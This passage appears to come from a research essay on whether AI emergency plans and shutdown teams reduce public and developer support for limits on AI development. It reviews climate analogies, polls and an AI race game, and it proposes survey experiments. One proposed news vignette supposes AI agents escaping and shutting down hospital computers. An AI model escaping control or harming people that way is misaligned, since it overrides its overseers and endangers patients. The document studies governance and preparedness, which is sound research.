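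Scientists tested iron fertilisation in more than a dozen trials. The results cast doubt on whether it stored much carbon and raised concerns about side effects. Policy reports became less favourable, and funders moved to other ways of removing carbon. Among experts who favour using several removal methods together, fewer than one in ten now want to include iron fertilisation.

The article uses this history to argue for research on solar geoengineering, so the case may have been chosen because it turned out well. The case also doesn't show whether the trials affected how much countries cut their emissions. It does show that testing a remedy can make people trust it less, if the tests are honest and the results are public. A failed AI shutdown exercise might also lower trust in the shutdown plan, but a success against a weak simulated AI could raise it, so the agency running the exercise should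 publish how capable the simulated AI was.

### Evidence from AI itself

Opinions about AI may be easier to shift than opinions about climate change, which many people made up their minds about years ago. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. Positive messages made people more optimistic and reduced their support for regulation, though none of the messages concerned rogue AI.

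How politicians present a plan could matter as much as what is in it. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, found that 57 percent of voters wanted to ban data centres in their area, but only 38 percent did when the question offered safety standards as an alternative. The institute is an advocacy group, and the poll did not test readiness, because safety standards are a form of prevention. Still, the result suggests that support for limits would fall more if a government offered emergency powers instead of limits than if it proposed both together.

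The closest test of whether developers take more risks is a game studied by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analysed the choices of 338 people, each playing a company racing one rival. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more right away. The player ahead at the end won a prize, but each unsafe choice raised the chance that a winner would lose everything, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game.

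If moral hazard were strong, players should take more risks when failure is less likely to hurt them. Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent versions, which was the comparison they had planned. Players made unsafe choices more often in the 10 percent version, which the researchers added later, but the difference was not statistically significant from the second round onwards.

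Rivals seemed to matter more. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of choosing unsafe development next were about 80 percent higher if the other had just made an unsafe move. Players also took more risks when they fell behind. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and the results do not prove that one player's choice caused the other's. But if real companies behave similarly, one company that cut its safety testing because it trusted an emergency team could pressure the others to do the same.

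The game leaves out the two features that matter most here, an emergency team and harm to people other than the player. Most of the damage from a rogue AI would fall on other people. Gan describes a theoretical model by Fudenberg and Koh in which a disaster would hurt both of two competing firms. The firms keep racing if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. Readiness that greatly reduced the harm from a disaster might therefore restart a race that fear had stopped. Companies are already racing, so this concern mainly applies to a future in which they have slowed down.

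| How readiness might weaken prevention | Nearest evidence | Result | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters feel safer and worry less | Experiments on geoengineering and adaptation | Little or no effect, unless the message oversells the remedy | The effect of an AI emergency plan, or of years of publicity for one |
| Developers and governments take more risks | The AI race game, and climate targets that count on carbon removal | Mixed, and hard to interpret | What companies do when a real team stands ready |
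| Contained accidents cause too little alarm | Spending after natural disasters | Damage did not clearly lead to more preparedness | Whether a contained accident changes minds less than a destructive one |

None of these studies compares contained accidents with uncontained ones, so the worry about contained accidents remains untested. That worry is also the hardest to study in the real world, because accidents are few and the contained ones often stay secret.

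### Why the climate results may not transfer

Climate experiments measure how people respond to a few paragraphs they read once. A government that built an AI emergency agency would hold press conferences, run drills and appear in the news for years. This repetition could reassure people more, or they could stop noticing it.

Climate change also does its damage gradually, so voters can see that half the warming would be better than all of it. Someone who sees rogue AI as an all-or-nothing danger might reason differently. If an emergency team seems able to remove the whole danger, limits on development may look pointless, as the dikes did to the island's dike office. News of a team that seems unable to help should not change that person's view of the limits.

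Even a reliable measure of opinion would not show how much prevention would be lost. Losing 2 voters in 100 might not affect a law with broad support but could defeat one about to pass by a single vote. Readiness can make up for a larger loss of prevention when most crises are slow, so the small effects in the climate experiments are more reassuring to someone who expects slow crises.

### An experiment on AI policy

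No published experiment appears to test directly whether learning about AI emergency plans changes support for limits on AI. The design used by Antoan and colleagues could test this with only small changes. All participants would read the same short description of rogue AI, and anything else they read would be assigned at random.

| Group | Additional message | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Baseline |
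| 2 | Proposed limits on development | Shows how far an argument for prevention can move people |
| 3 | An emergency plan, including the cases in which it would fail | Tests whether honest readiness lowers support |
| 4 | The limits and the honest plan together | Tests whether presenting both protects support for limits |
| 5 | An emergency plan that officials promise will work | Tests overselling |

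Participants would then rate a licensing law, a cap on training and a complete halt on separate scales. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which surveyed Americans' support for weaker and stronger rules on AI, could supply some of the questions. Participants should divide a fixed budget between prevention and response only after giving these ratings. Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel pose a similar direct trade-off for climate policy in *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation*. Dividing the budget first would distort the ratings, because participants can give more to one side only by giving less to the other. Participants could also donate real money to a group campaigning for limits, as in Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's experiment, and answer the questions again a month later.

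An experiment would need about 2,000 people per group, or 10,000 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 0.05 standard deviations. This assumes the same precision per person as in the experiment by Antoan and colleagues, who had roughly 630 people in each group and made their estimates more precise by asking about political views and concern beforehand. A smaller experiment that found no effect would not rule out a change of this size.

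A second experiment could test how contained accidents affect political support. Participants would read one of three realistic news reports about an AI company. In the first, AI agents escape and shut down several hospitals' computers. In the second, the agents escape, but a response team stops them an hour before they can shut down the computers. The third mentions no escape. If support for limits rose almost as much after the contained escape as after the destructive one, containment would give up little political support as long as companies had to report what happened. If support rose only after the destructive escape, Cappelen and colleagues' argument would look stronger, though the ethical objection to letting accidents happen would remain. The researchers would have to tell participants afterwards that the report was invented.

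Fernández Domingos and Han's race could be used to study developers if bystanders as well as players could suffer losses, and if an emergency team halved the bystanders' losses. In one version, the team would also halve the reckless player's loss, and in another, that player would bear the full loss. If players made more unsafe choices only in the first version, that would suggest that liability can prevent moral hazard. Some players should also race without a rival, to separate the team's effect from that of competition.

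The survey's respondents were online volunteers rather than executives, so it would be worth repeating with people who build or regulate AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) shows that this is practical. In that study, AI researchers and members of the public rated how much they would support a project whose AI they believed to have experiences of its own, and only some of them read that safeguards against its suffering were in place. Small effects would be hard to detect among experts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts became only slightly more concerned after reading texts about AI safety, and the data could not establish that the texts had any effect. With 200 experts in each group and no adjustment for earlier views, an experiment would reliably detect only changes of about 0.28 standard deviations or more, which is several times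 larger than the effects Antoan and colleagues were looking for.

Researchers could measure the effect on laws more directly by tracking what legislatures do. American states will probably adopt AI emergency powers at different times, if at all. Researchers could record support for limits in each state before and after adoption, and count how many bills on licensing or audits later pass. States with more concern about AI will tend to adopt both kinds of law, which would hide any moral hazard. The most informative comparison would therefore be between states where an emergency powers bill narrowly passed and states where one narrowly failed.
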